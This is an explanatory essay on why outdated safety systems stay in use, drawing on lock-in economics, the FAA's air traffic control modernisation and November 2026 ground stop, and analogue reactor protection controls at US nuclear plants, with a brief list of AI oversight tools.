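# Why outdated safety systems stay in use, and whether AI oversight tools will do the same

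## What outdated safety infrastructure is and how lock-in works

Safety infrastructure is the equipment, tests, standards and rules used to keep a hazardous activity safe or to check that it is. Examples include airport radar, the emissions test for new car models, the encryption behind bank transfers and laws that set how strong dikes must be. Regulators and operators often keep these things for decades after better ones exist. This is sometimes prudent, but sometimes it leaves people relying on a check that no longer detects the problems it was designed to detect. Governments and AI companies are now building tools to judge and supervise artificial intelligence, which changes much faster than aircraft or dikes. The older cases are some of the best evidence available on whether these tools will also stay in use after they stop being useful.

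A legacy system is one still in use although its parts, support, skills or underlying assumptions are disappearing. In office computing, the word usually means software that its maker no longer supports. *Legacy Technology in Transport* (James, 2025) found the meaning less clear-cut in rail, aviation and other long-lived fields. There, it can also refer to certification lock-in (any change means proving the system safe again), a dwindling number of suppliers, or a dependency that nobody noticed until one tool, driver or specialist retired.

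### Four ways of going out of date

A safety system can become outdated in four ways. The simplest is that parts fail, as when cables crack or relays stick, and the remedy is maintenance. Support can also end while the equipment still works, because the manufacturer drops the product or the last engineer who understood it leaves. Third, the hazard can change, so that a device still meets its specification but the specification was written for an older danger. Finally, a better method may appear, which makes the old system outdated even if it works as well as before.

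The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already treats the first two, physical ageing and technological obsolescence, as separate problems in its safety guide for nuclear power plants. In a plan to revise that guide, the IAEA (2025) proposed adding the obsolescence of codes and standards. The problems can also make each other worse. Worn control equipment can reduce a plant's safety margins, and the agency's report *Management of Ageing and Obsolescence of Instrumentation and Control Systems* notes that obsolescence then makes suitable replacements hard to find.

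An old system that still works is not necessarily obsolete, and newer equipment may not last as long. In interviews for Energiforsk's *Process for managing ageing of I&C equipment* (2025), people at several Nordic nuclear plants complained that new control components have significantly shorter lives and include programmable parts. For ordinary commercial equipment, economists' rule of thumb is that a firm should keep a machine it has already paid for as long as its running cost per unit of output is below the full cost per unit of a new one, including the purchase price. For safety equipment, the comparison must also include the expected cost of accidents under both the old and new systems. That is the hardest part to estimate, because nobody observes this cost directly until an accident happens.

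### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence means that earlier choices make later ones easier or harder. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes the standard example, the typewriter keyboard. In its account, the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine around 1870 so that its typebars, the metal arms that strike the paper, would clash less often. Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned only slightly more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs soon eliminated typebars, which removed the engineering reason for QWERTY, and some had a keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of those rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

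David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY layout from the beginning. He named three conditions. First, the parts of the system were technically interrelated, because a typewriter was of little use without a typist who knew its keys. Second, there were economies of scale, since each additional QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine a better purchase, and each additional machine made QWERTY more useful to learn. Third, investment was nearly irreversible, because typists could not carry their training over to another layout. By the 1890s manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn theirs, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

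Economists use the term "installed base" for all the users, devices and procedures that already depend on a system. David's story suggests that the users and procedures may be the most expensive part to change. A new alarm panel, for example, may cost far less than retraining every operator and rewriting every manual that refers to the old one.

W. Brian Arthur, an economist then at Stanford, had worked out the mathematics shortly before. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined two technologies, A and B, and two equally numerous types of adopter who arrive in random order. One type naturally prefers A and the other B. For both, a technology becomes more attractive with each person who has already chosen it. Take someone who prefers B. This person gets a + s·n(A) from technology A and b + s·n(B) from technology B, where n counts the earlier adopters,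 s is what each of them adds, and b is larger than a. The person will abandon B once

n(A) − n(B) > (b − a) / s.

If people who prefer B value it by an extra 5, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value, they will choose A once it leads by more than 50 adopters. From then on, everyone chooses A, so its lead keeps growing and B gets no more customers. The same happens in reverse if B gets far enough ahead. Until one technology reaches that lead, the gap between them changes at random, so an observer who knows everyone's preferences but not the order in which they arrive can't predict which will win. The winner is not necessarily the better technology. Small inducements that would have changed the outcome early on have no effect after one technology is locked in.

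That end point is lock-in: a state in which a system stays in use although those responsible would not choose it if starting afresh.

Keyboards are consumer goods, though, and most safety infrastructure rests on public rules. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) applied the argument to institutions. He defined path dependence more narrowly than David had, as a process in which leaving becomes harder the longer one stays. He took four causes of this from Arthur: large set-up costs, skills that people acquire through use, the benefit of doing what others do, and the expectation that others will go on doing it. All four occur in public policy, and Pierson thought that politics has weaker correctives than markets. A badly performing agency seldom loses its customers to a competitor. Results are hard to measure, so mistakes can go unrecognised for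 years. Elected officials focus on the next election. The people who write rules often deliberately make them hard to change, to bind their successors.

A safety rule that a minister could drop in an afternoon would protect few people. But whatever shields a rule from lobbying also keeps it in place after it becomes outdated.

### The case against lock-in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that all this proves less than it seems to. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* sorts the claims by strength. In the weakest, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when a factory picks one of two equally good power systems and keeps it for decades. In a stronger claim, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis consider that regrettable but not inefficient. Only the strongest claim describes a real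 failure, in which a feasible improvement exists or existed, someone knows or could find out about it, and it still does not happen. They call such an error remediable and think it is rare.

Liebowitz and Margolis's reason is that someone can profit by fixing a remediable error. In one of Arthur's later examples, a first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, although B serves everyone better once more than thirty people use it. Arthur expected A to win. Liebowitz and Margolis asked who knows these payoffs. If the adopters do, and can see that there will be many of them, they can all choose B from the start. If nobody does, it is hard to see how B was an available alternative. If only a few people do, they can buy the rights to B, pay early adopters to take it and recover the money later. By this argument, harmful lock-in requires someone who knows which technology is better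 but cannot profit from that knowledge.

They also offered Betamax as a counterexample to the keyboard. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in 1975 and had the American market nearly to itself for almost two years. RCA began selling the rival VHS format in the summer of 1977, with twice the recording time. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States, and by 1983 Betamax's share of the world market had fallen to 12 percent. Its head start and existing users did not keep it ahead of a rival with an advantage that buyers cared about.

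Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to its best-known rival, the keyboard layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David had relied on wartime US Navy experiments, which reported that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard would pay for itself within ten days. *Typing Errors* (1996), Liebowitz and Margolis's popular account in Reason, criticizes the Navy report's method. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak gained 75 percent in speed, while eighteen given further training on QWERTY gained 28 percent. But the experimenters compared the first and last test scores for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's leading expert on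 time-and-motion studies at the time, and a later investigator reported that he had run the experiment himself.

That is damaging, and nobody should now cite the keyboard as a proven case of a market stuck with the worse product. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and describes QWERTY and its French and German variants as efficient solutions to their first users' needs. But manufacturers did converge on one layout after its original purpose had lapsed, and for the reasons David gave, whether or not typists lost anything by it.

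The objection is also limited to markets, as Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) acknowledged. They wrote that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes lacked empirical support in private markets, but added, "In nonmarket contexts less is known." Pierson, on the other side of the debate, drew the same distinction, noting that nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital on the gains it will bring over thirty years. Much safety infrastructure is in that position, since a regulator picks the test, companies pay for it, and the people it protects have usually never heard of it.

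Liebowitz and Margolis provide a good standard for proving that a delay was a failure. One has to show that people at the time knew of a replacement, and that its benefits outweighed all the drawbacks of switching to it, including the risk of the changeover. Two simple models show how delays at one organisation or many can count as failures by this standard even when every decision looks sensible.

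### A hundred users who will not move alone

Suppose 100 users share an old system. Each gets a benefit of 10, plus 0.1 for every user on the same system, including itself, for a total of 20. A new system gives 15 plus the same 0.1 per user, so if everyone moved, each would get 25. But the first user to move would get only 15.1, a loss of 4.9, so nobody moves. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which no one gains by changing course alone. Having all 100 users on the new system would also be an equilibrium, and every user would be better off.

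This lock-in is easier to escape than it looks. The second mover would lose 4.7, the third 4.5, and the twenty-fifth only 0.1. The twenty-sixth would gain by moving, and the rest would then follow on their own. Someone could cover the early movers' losses for one round by paying out 62.5 in total, and the resulting improvement would be worth 500 in every round afterwards. This is the profit opportunity that Liebowitz and Margolis had in mind. It works if some party can collect a share of the 500, which the owner of a video format can do but an aviation or dike authority mostly cannot.

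A government can instead order everyone to switch. Pierson pointed to Britain's shift to metric units, which the government required and which scattered private decisions might never have achieved. He also warned against reading too much into the example, since switching was fairly cheap and the main problem was getting everyone to do it at once. Changing railway gauge is harder because each line has to pay for physical work as well as negotiate with its neighbours. A line gains from having the same track width as the lines it adjoins, so railways are reluctant to convert unless those lines convert too, as the EH.Net encyclopedia's entry *Path Dependence* describes. In the model, the hundred users are right to keep the old system if converting costs each of them more than the extra 5 per round they would gain over the life of the new one.

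### Why one more year always looks cheap

Even a single operator can have reason to delay replacing a safety system, as in this example with invented figures. A failure of the operator's system would cost $2 billion. Replacing the system costs $300 million and carries a 5 percent risk of causing the same failure during the changeover. That risk adds $100 million, so the expected cost of replacement is $400 million. The old system has a 2 percent chance of failing this year, and that chance rises by one percentage point a year as the system ages.

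| Year | Risk of failure | Expected cost that year ($ million) | Running total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 3% | 60 | 100 |
| 3 | 4% | 80 | 180 |
| 4 | 5% | 100 | 280 |
| 5 | 6% | 120 | 400 |
| 6 | 7% | 140 | 540 |
| 7 | 8% | 160 | 700 |
| 8 | 9% | 180 | 880 |
| 9 | 10% | 200 | 1,080 |
| 10 | 11% | 220 | 1,300 |

In any single year, keeping the old system costs less than replacing it, so a manager who compares this year's risk with this year's bill will keep it every time. Over the decade, the expected cost of keeping it is $1.3 billion, more than three times the price of replacing it at the start. The chance of at least one failure in those ten years is about 49 percent.

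These calculations assume that the new system never fails, and that after a failure the operator repairs the old one and keeps using it. They also leave out interest. At a rate of 10 percent, waiting one year would cost nothing extra, but waiting a second year would, so a short delay can be defensible even here.

The decision depends largely on how far ahead the person making it has to look. An official who answers for four years compares $280 million for waiting with $400 million for replacing the system, and waits. A successor who takes over in year five, also for four years, faces $600 million and replaces it at once. Only an operator that budgets one year at a time keeps waiting to the end. The first official has an 87 percent chance of leaving office without a failure and with $300 million unspent, in which case they will look thrifty. Pierson quotes David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget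 director, who declined in 1981 to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

Budget rules can have the same effect even on people who plan ahead. The National Research Council's *Aging Avionics in Military Aircraft* (2001) describes a radar upgrade for the US Air Force's F-15 fighter. The contract dated from 1997 and the first unit from 1999, but a funding gap was due to halt production for two years, so the last aircraft would not get its radar until 2009. The council judged that some of the new radar's own parts were almost certain to become obsolete in that time. Managers could not freely move money to where it was needed, because Congress funds development, purchase and maintenance separately. The council also found that it was hard to get money for work that costs more at first but saves more later. Air traffic control also has budget problems because it depends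 on annual funding, and it needs thousands of users to change over together.

### The AI oversight tools

AI oversight tooling is the collective name for the thresholds, tests, monitors, audits and standards that people use to judge or supervise AI systems. These tools are young and few procedures depend on them yet. In Arthur's model that is the stage at which a small push still changes the outcome. Four kinds matter most at present:

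- Training-compute thresholds: amounts of computation used in training above which legal duties apply to an AI model or its developer.
- Capability tests: sets of tasks that measure what an AI system can do, especially anything dangerous.
- Monitoring of written reasoning: checks on the text that a model produces while working towards an answer.
- Outside audits and technical standards: independent examinations of developers and their systems, and the written criteria that examiners apply.

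## US air traffic control and the 2026 nationwide ground stop

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States and has been trying to replace its equipment since 1982. Controllers use this equipment to locate aircraft, talk to pilots and follow the weather for up to 50,000 flights a day, and much of it is decades old. The FAA has launched one large replacement programme after another, so reluctance to change can't fully explain why old equipment is still in use. Its record shows how replacement can fail even when nearly everyone wants it. An attempt to install new equipment also caused an outage on 13 November 2026.

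### Two programmes that fell short

The FAA published its first comprehensive plan to modernise air traffic control in February 1982. It expected to spend about $10 billion and to see the full benefits by the late 1990s. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has followed the work ever since. According to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024), by 1995 the estimate had risen to $36 billion and the FAA had been forced to drastically rework the largest component, the Advanced Automation System, which was meant to give controllers new computers, software and workstations. GAO put the whole effort on its list of high-risk federal programmes that year, and in 2003 it found the modernisation still far from complete. The FAA had underestimated the complexity of the work and the resources it needed, supervised its contractors too loosely, and lost control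 of the requirements for the new systems.

Unlike the users in the keyboard and railway examples, the FAA decided to switch but could not finish. People still rely on the old equipment, as in those examples, but the money for replacing it has also been spent.

In 2003, Congress started the second programme, the Next Generation Air Transportation System (NextGen), to move air traffic control from ground-based radar to satellite navigation and digital communications. The FAA planned to finish by 2025, but by November 2023 it expected to need until at least 2030. It had spent at least $14 billion between fiscal years 2007 and 2022 and expected the total to reach about $22 billion.

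NextGen delivered some of what the FAA had promised. More reliable digital communications reached airport towers on schedule, but the FAA missed its September 2021 date for the facilities that handle flights between airports. Aircraft in most controlled airspace must now carry equipment that broadcasts a precise GPS position. The government made this compulsory, so thousands of aircraft owners did not wait for one another to install it. The FAA had long expected the technology to let aircraft fly closer together, but in 2024 GAO still described this as an expected benefit.

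At a House hearing on 1 December 2026, Texas Republican Troy Nehls said that the FAA had deployed less than 20 percent of NextGen and called it an "absolute failure" (Skinner, 2026, *FAA Upgrade Called ‘Absolute Failure’ During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing*). GAO was less critical and found mixed progress.

FAA officials blamed the delays partly on the pandemic, which they estimated had cost NextGen $225 million, and partly on a flat budget of about $1 billion a year. GAO checked the budget documents and found that the FAA had generally received what the president requested for NextGen, so any shortage began with the requests. The old equipment was expensive too. According to *L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026), published in the trade publication CRN, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford has said that the agency spends $1 billion a year maintaining its 1980s telecommunications network. That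 is about as much as the whole of NextGen received each year.

### How equipment becomes impossible to support

On 11 January 2023, the Notice to Air Missions (NOTAM) system, which sends pilots notices about hazards, failed. The FAA grounded all departing aircraft for about two hours. Airlines cancelled more than 1,300 flights that day, and almost 10,000 others ran late. The system was over 30 years old, and GAO attributes the shutdown to ageing equipment. According to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), the FAA later determined that the immediate cause was contract workers deleting critical files. People can delete files from a new system too, so the outage is weaker evidence against old equipment than it seems. The same system was still in use when GAO published its audit twenty months after the outage.

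The failure prompted the FAA to rate the sustainability of each of its 138 air traffic control systems from A (least sustainable) to E. It rated 51 unsustainable (A or B) and 54 potentially unsustainable (C). Of these 105 systems, 58 are critical to the safety and efficiency of the airspace.

"Unsustainable" here refers to problems with funding and maintenance, not to whether a system is dangerous to fly with. An A rating means that spares and maintenance money are badly short, with little or no money for renewal. A B rating means serious shortfalls in funding or in the ability to maintain the system. FAA officials told GAO the exercise had also satisfied them that there were enough backups to avoid a catastrophe.

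The FAA reported at least one problem typical of old equipment for 74 of the 105 systems. It had trouble finding people able to maintain 62 of them and spare parts for 61. Only 11 no longer met the FAA's needs, so most of the equipment still does its job, but the technicians and parts needed to maintain it are getting harder to find. For example, the FAA has about 1,257 instrument landing systems, which guide aircraft on their final approach. Most are more than 25 years old, and manufacturers no longer support the most common equipment. For another system, technicians salvage components that nobody makes any more from spare units. Bedford has told Congress that workers sometimes 3D-print replacement parts.

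GAO picked out 17 systems as especially worrying because they were unsustainable, critical and years away from any fix. It withheld their names as sensitive. This table groups them by when the FAA, as of May 2024, expected to finish modernising them.

| Planned completion | Number of systems | Ages in years |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3 | 7, 20, 30 |
| 2031 | 7 | 21, 25, 28, 30, 36, 46, 50 |
| 2034 or 2035 | 3 | 6, 21, 30 |
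| No project | 4 | 2, 30, 30, 33 |

GAO described the waits as at least six years and in some cases 10 to 13. Three of the systems were less than eight years old, so age alone is a poor guide, because equipment can lack spare parts and maintenance funding almost as soon as it enters service.

The waits are long partly because each replacement is slow. For 11 large projects that GAO examined, the FAA planned to take an average of 12 years and 8 months to finish installation, and 15 to 19 years for four of them. At the average pace, an agency would have to start replacing equipment when it was about seven years old to retire it at 20. Representatives of the controllers' and technicians' unions told GAO that the FAA should draw up investment plans well before a system becomes unsustainable.

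Much of the time passes before installation begins. The 11 projects took an average of 4 years and 7 months to set a baseline, the approved cost, schedule and performance against which managers measure a project. The FAA's investment board doesn't include a project in its quarterly reviews until it has a baseline, so the projects that took longest to set one got the least scrutiny. Five of the nine projects with baselines later departed from them significantly.

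Four of the worrying systems had no modernisation project. The FAA had rated its systems to decide where to put money, but officials said the results came too late for the 2024 update of its long-range plan. The agency intended to keep one of the four running until 2035, when it expected a new communications programme to replace it, but had committed no money to that replacement. It shares another with the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. An earlier plan to modernise that shared system had proved unworkable, and in March 2024 officials were considering whether to start talks among the three agencies the following year.

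An independent review team, set up after the NOTAM failure, recommended changing the budget process so that the FAA could renew its technology in steps, as private companies do. Of the 64 FAA projects under way in late 2023, 42 were already renewals of a kind, which would refresh, maintain or add to existing equipment without giving controllers anything new. This can be a sensible way to keep a system running, but it also adds to the installed equipment that a later project has to replace.

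GAO has since closed five of its seven recommendations as implemented. One of the five asked the FAA to document that three senior officials approved certain business cases every year, as the FAA's own rules required. The FAA removed the requirement and had a specialist branch score the business cases instead. The two still open, which are closer to the main problem, ask the FAA to tell Congress how it is reducing the risk from every unsustainable and critical system, and to set baselines promptly.

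### The current programme

In May 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a third programme, the Brand New Air Traffic Control System. Congress gave it $12.5 billion that July. The first phase, due by December 2028, includes communications, surveillance, weather and training equipment. The FAA plans to modernise its voice radio systems nine years earlier than it had intended. A second phase is to provide new automation for tracking aircraft and managing traffic, covering much the same functions as the Advanced Automation System of the 1980s. The FAA estimates that this phase will cost about $10.2 billion, not counting buildings. As of September 2026, the FAA had no date for starting or finishing it, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026).

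The FAA has moved quickly on one part of the work, replacing old copper lines with optical fibre. By May 2026 it reported that it had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 lines. On 1 December, Bedford told the House aviation subcommittee that the FAA had converted 3,700 and had 1,500 left, as Burke reported. At that pace the rest would take another eight or nine months. The FAA can evidently replace equipment quickly when it has the money and the task is the same at thousands of sites. Automation software is a different kind of job, and it caused the 1982 plan to fail.

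GAO also found that the FAA had 11,389 separate project schedules for the first phase and had not integrated them. Several projects had installations planned at the same sites, and the FAA had generally not tried to coordinate them to reduce disruption to controllers. The FAA also had no reliable estimate of the programme's lifetime cost. Its figures left out the government's own costs, most of the first phase's running costs and all of the second phase's costs, and officials could not produce the analysis behind them. GAO warned that the FAA risked repeating its history of overruns and delays. The Department of Transportation only partly accepted the recommendations to fix the schedule and the estimate.

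### 13 November 2026, step by step

L3Harris, a technology and defence contractor, runs the FAA's telecommunications network, which carries radar data and radio traffic between remote sites and control centres. Part of the network still uses time-division multiplexing, a telephone-era method that gives each circuit its own recurring time slots on a shared line. Newer networks cut data into packets, label each with an address and send them as capacity allows. During the changeover, devices have to translate between the two so that they can work together.

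On 21 October, an L3Harris technician tried to install a new device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed. The contractor tried again on Friday 13 November. Bedford told the House subcommittee, NPR reported, that the main fibre line to the site had a fault the technician didn't know about. The fault made the connection unstable, so the device could not configure itself properly. The technician forced the change through, setting off a cascade on a backup copper line that flooded the network with signals.

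The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. According to the *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (Halldale, 2026), these attempts disrupted radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of the 22 en route centres, which control flights between airports. The instability also spread to several facilities that handle aircraft approaching and leaving airports. The FAA halted departures nationwide at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time.

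Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft then in the air landed safely.

Investigators found excess network traffic at two places, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., four and three-quarter hours after the halt began. The FAA then switched off the broadcast function on the routers where the trouble had started and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones. A broadcast goes to every device on a network instead of a single recipient, which may be how problems at two sites disrupted most of the country.

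This was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of September 11, 2001. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA cautions that the halt did not directly cause all of them. CNA's *L3Harris blames router 'incompatibility' in US ground stop* (2026) gives a broader count of more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers disrupted. The halt was itself a safety measure, which the FAA took "out of an abundance of caution" (*Nationwide Ground Stop*, FAA question-and-answer page). It worked in that nobody was hurt, but controllers at most of the country's en route centres had been working with disrupted radar or radio while thousands of aircraft were in the air.

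### Competing explanations

Within days the FAA blamed its legacy network and said its modernisation work was not responsible. None of the towers it had upgraded with the new funding had gone down.

L3Harris (2026) published its explanation on 30 November, the day before the House hearing. It described an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre on one circuit. The company said that years of testing had not revealed the problem and that it had asked the router's manufacturer for a software change. It did not name the manufacturer or the two types of router.

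The new device came from Juniper, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday* reported that HPE first said the feature involved had worked as intended. After the L3Harris statement, HPE told Burke that the device had performed exactly as L3Harris had configured it. HPE's chief executive said the device was only a bridge between old circuits and new ones, not a router. HPE also said that it did not make the router for which L3Harris wanted new software. The FAA is replacing Cisco equipment that is about 20 years old, so HPE's denial suggests that the router is Cisco's. Cisco has refused to comment, and L3Harris would not say which company it meant.

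Bedford's testimony on 1 December supported more than one of these versions. He blamed bad installation and configuration, and a design flaw that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed until three elements combined at the same moment. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes the installation as the preliminary root cause.

*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that Duffy had already faulted L3Harris for being slow to find and contain the problem, while Bedford said he took full responsibility. An earlier outage, in 2009, delayed 820 flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router that a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris, had misconfigured.

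These accounts overlap more than the dispute over blame suggests. The failure may have required all three causes: a faulty line, a forced configuration and two devices that handled each other's messages badly. But they need different remedies, because better supervision of installers would not correct a design flaw, and new software for one router would not stop another technician from forcing a change through. By early December, L3Harris had not publicly explained why the flood spread so far or said how long it took to trace.

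### The risk of switching over

The work at El Dorado doesn't fit neatly as either modernisation or maintenance. Bedford described it as part of the modernisation in his December testimony, but he had earlier called the replacement of old Cisco routers "ordinary course-of-business stuff". The label affects whether the outage is blamed on replacing old equipment or on keeping it. The trouble began when L3Harris connected a new device to an old network, though the FAA says that 68 similar devices had been installed elsewhere without a problem. Old and new equipment can each meet its own specification and still fail in combination, because the engineers who wrote the older specification could not have tested for devices that did not yet exist.

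A risk too small to show up in the first few dozen installations can still be serious over a whole programme. Sixty-eight installations went cleanly, but if each had a 1 percent chance of going badly wrong, a run that long would still happen about half the time. Bedford has spoken of replacing 2,000 of the old routers. At that rate, about 20 of those jobs would go badly wrong. This calculation is too simple, because it treats every installation as equally risky and independent of the rest, and few such failures would ground the whole country.

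A gradual changeover also creates more mixed connections before it removes them. Imagine a large network in which any site may exchange data with any other. If a share p of the sites has new equipment, the share of connections that join an old site to a new one is about

2p(1 − p).

That share is 18 percent when a tenth of the sites have changed, 50 percent when half have, and 18 percent again when only a tenth remain. Real networks have hubs and are less even, but old and new equipment generally meet most often in the middle of a changeover. A programme that stalls near the middle leaves its operator exposed for years. Measured by copper lines, the FAA was halfway through its changeover around May 2026 and about 70 percent through by November.

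At El Dorado, the cascade ran along the old copper line that had been kept as a backup. Keeping an old line as a backup is usually prudent, but it can spread a failure if nothing isolates it from the fault.

The earlier example of an operator who puts off replacement for a decade assumed a fixed 5 percent risk of failure during the changeover. The FAA's experience suggests that operators have some control over that risk. After the first attempt failed, L3Harris had more than three weeks to find the faulty line. It made the second attempt on a Friday afternoon, when an outage strands far more people than it would in the middle of the night. The FAA could evidently switch off the broadcast function on about 60 routers quickly, and doing so beforehand might have contained the flood.

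Delay probably also makes the changeover riskier, because an operator needs people who understand the old equipment both to maintain it and to replace it safely. The FAA already has trouble finding such people for 62 systems, and some of those who remain are close to retirement.

On 17 November the FAA confirmed that it was halting the installation of Juniper routers, according to ABC News' *FAA halts router installation following nationwide ground stop* (2026). Airways' *Senators Urge FAA to Pause Juniper Router Deployment* reported that Senate Democrats wanted more testing before installation resumed. A pause is reasonable while the cause of the ground stop is uncertain, but it leaves the network running on a mix of Juniper and other routers.

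Days before the outage, the administration was seeking $30 billion for air traffic control. Afterwards it raised the request to about $50 billion. At the House hearing, the Illinois Democrat Jesús García asked why the figure had risen by $20 billion in five days. Bedford replied that this was above his pay grade, NPR reported. Members of both parties wanted an itemised account, and some pointed out that the FAA had not yet used billions of the original $12.5 billion. Bedford answered that part of that money was for later expenses, such as buildings, and that he urgently needed another $10 billion for large items, including a new software platform.

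A visible failure can lead to funding even when years of audits have not. But the FAA made this request less than three months after GAO found that the FAA lacked a reliable cost estimate and a joint schedule. Without those, it is hard to judge how many installations the FAA can safely carry out at once.

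## Nuclear power plants: why operators kept analogue safety controls

The owner of an American nuclear power plant has to persuade a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), before replacing the controls that shut a reactor down in an emergency, whereas the FAA can largely decide for itself when to replace its equipment. The United States had 94 reactors at 55 operating plants in January 2026, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026). These plants already use some digital equipment, but much of the fleet still relies on analogue controls, as the NRC (2026) noted that month when it approved a conversion to digital controls at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania.

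### What a protection system does

A reactor protection system compares measurements such as pressure, water level and neutron count with fixed limits. If a measurement crosses its limit, the system inserts control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. A companion system starts emergency cooling. In a common arrangement, each measurement has four separate channels with their own sensors, and the reactor shuts down if any two of them signal a problem, so a single faulty channel can't prevent a needed shutdown or cause an unnecessary one.

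In an analogue system, each sensor sends an electric current that rises and falls with the measurement. A circuit switches when the current passes a set level, and relays or simple electronics count how many circuits have switched. In a digital system, software does the comparing and counting. Constellation, which owns Limerick, describes a digital design in its *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply Risk Informed Completion Time* (2026). Four channels each determine whether a measurement has crossed its limit, then pass their results to separate divisions that combine them.

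Digital equipment can test itself continuously, and its settings don't drift the way analogue ones do, so technicians have less to check and recalibrate. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) pointed out that this gain is limited because most sensors remain analogue and will still drift.

### One fault in every channel

Having four channels protects against failures that happen independently. Suppose each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a real emergency. The system fails only if at least three of the four miss it, and the chance of that is about

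4 × (1/1,000)³ = 4 in a billion.

Now suppose all four channels run the same program, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it contains a mistake this emergency would expose. Such a mistake would make all four fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The overall risk rises to about 1 in 10,000, which is 25,000 times higher, and adding channels that run the same program would not reduce it. The NRC warns in its review guidance that hidden design defects in hardware or software can cause such failures.

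The usual remedy is diversity, which means adding a second system that does the same job in a different way. If the second system fails one time in 100, and for unrelated reasons, the chance of both failing in this example falls to one in a million. But the owner then has to buy and maintain two systems and satisfy the regulator about both.

In 1994, engineers at the Turkey Point plant in Florida discovered that the digital sequencers that start emergency equipment could fail to respond to a real signal while running self-tests. The sequencers all had this defect because they used the same software. The defect was in the self-test feature, which was supposed to make digital equipment more reliable.

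Analogue plants have common-cause failures too. In February 1983, both circuit breakers that should have shut down Unit 1 at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open on an automatic signal, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. Still, an analogue circuit does one simple thing, so engineers can test most of the ways it might behave, which they can't do for a large program.

### Why the old design has the advantage

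Federal regulations let an owner change a plant without NRC approval if the change meets certain conditions. One is that the change must not make possible a malfunction whose result differs from any in the plant's existing safety analysis. Swapping a worn analogue card for an identical one easily meets this condition. Putting the same new software into every channel may not, because the original analysis didn't cover a fault in that software. If it doesn't, the owner needs a licence amendment. At the Oconee plant in South Carolina, for example, Duke Energy could upgrade the non-safety controls without an amendment but needed one for the protection system, according to the trade magazine POWER.

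A plant owner that wants to replace analogue safety controls has to prove the new system safe, at its own expense and without knowing how long the review will take. The old system keeps its approval as long as it passes its routine tests, even as spare parts run out, and nobody has to show that keeping it is safer than replacing it. France and Britain, unlike the United States, require a review of each plant against modern standards every ten years, in which the owner also has to justify keeping the old equipment.

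In 1993 the NRC adopted a policy that also required applicants to assess whether a design had enough diversity and then, according to a later NRC summary, to analyse each possible common failure for each event in the safety analysis. If a shared fault could disable a safety function, applicants had to provide a different means of performing it.

The National Research Council's 1997 study covered eight topics, including common-mode software failures and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) practice of licensing digital systems case by case. Many software specialists believed that there were cheaper ways to make software reliable than redundancy and diversity, but the study found no agreement on what they were. By then the NRC had reviewed several conversions to digital systems and was still adapting its review plan to the new equipment. The NRC first responded formally to the study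 with a research plan, which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards discussed in *Proposed NRC Research Plan for Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2000).

### Three applications

| Plant | Application | Approval | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oconee | January 2008 | January 2010 | 2 years | In all three reactors by December 2013 |
| Diablo Canyon | October 2011 | December 2016 | 5 years 2 months | Owner dropped the project |
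| Limerick | September 2022 | January 2026 | 3 years 3 months | First installation planned for spring 2027 |

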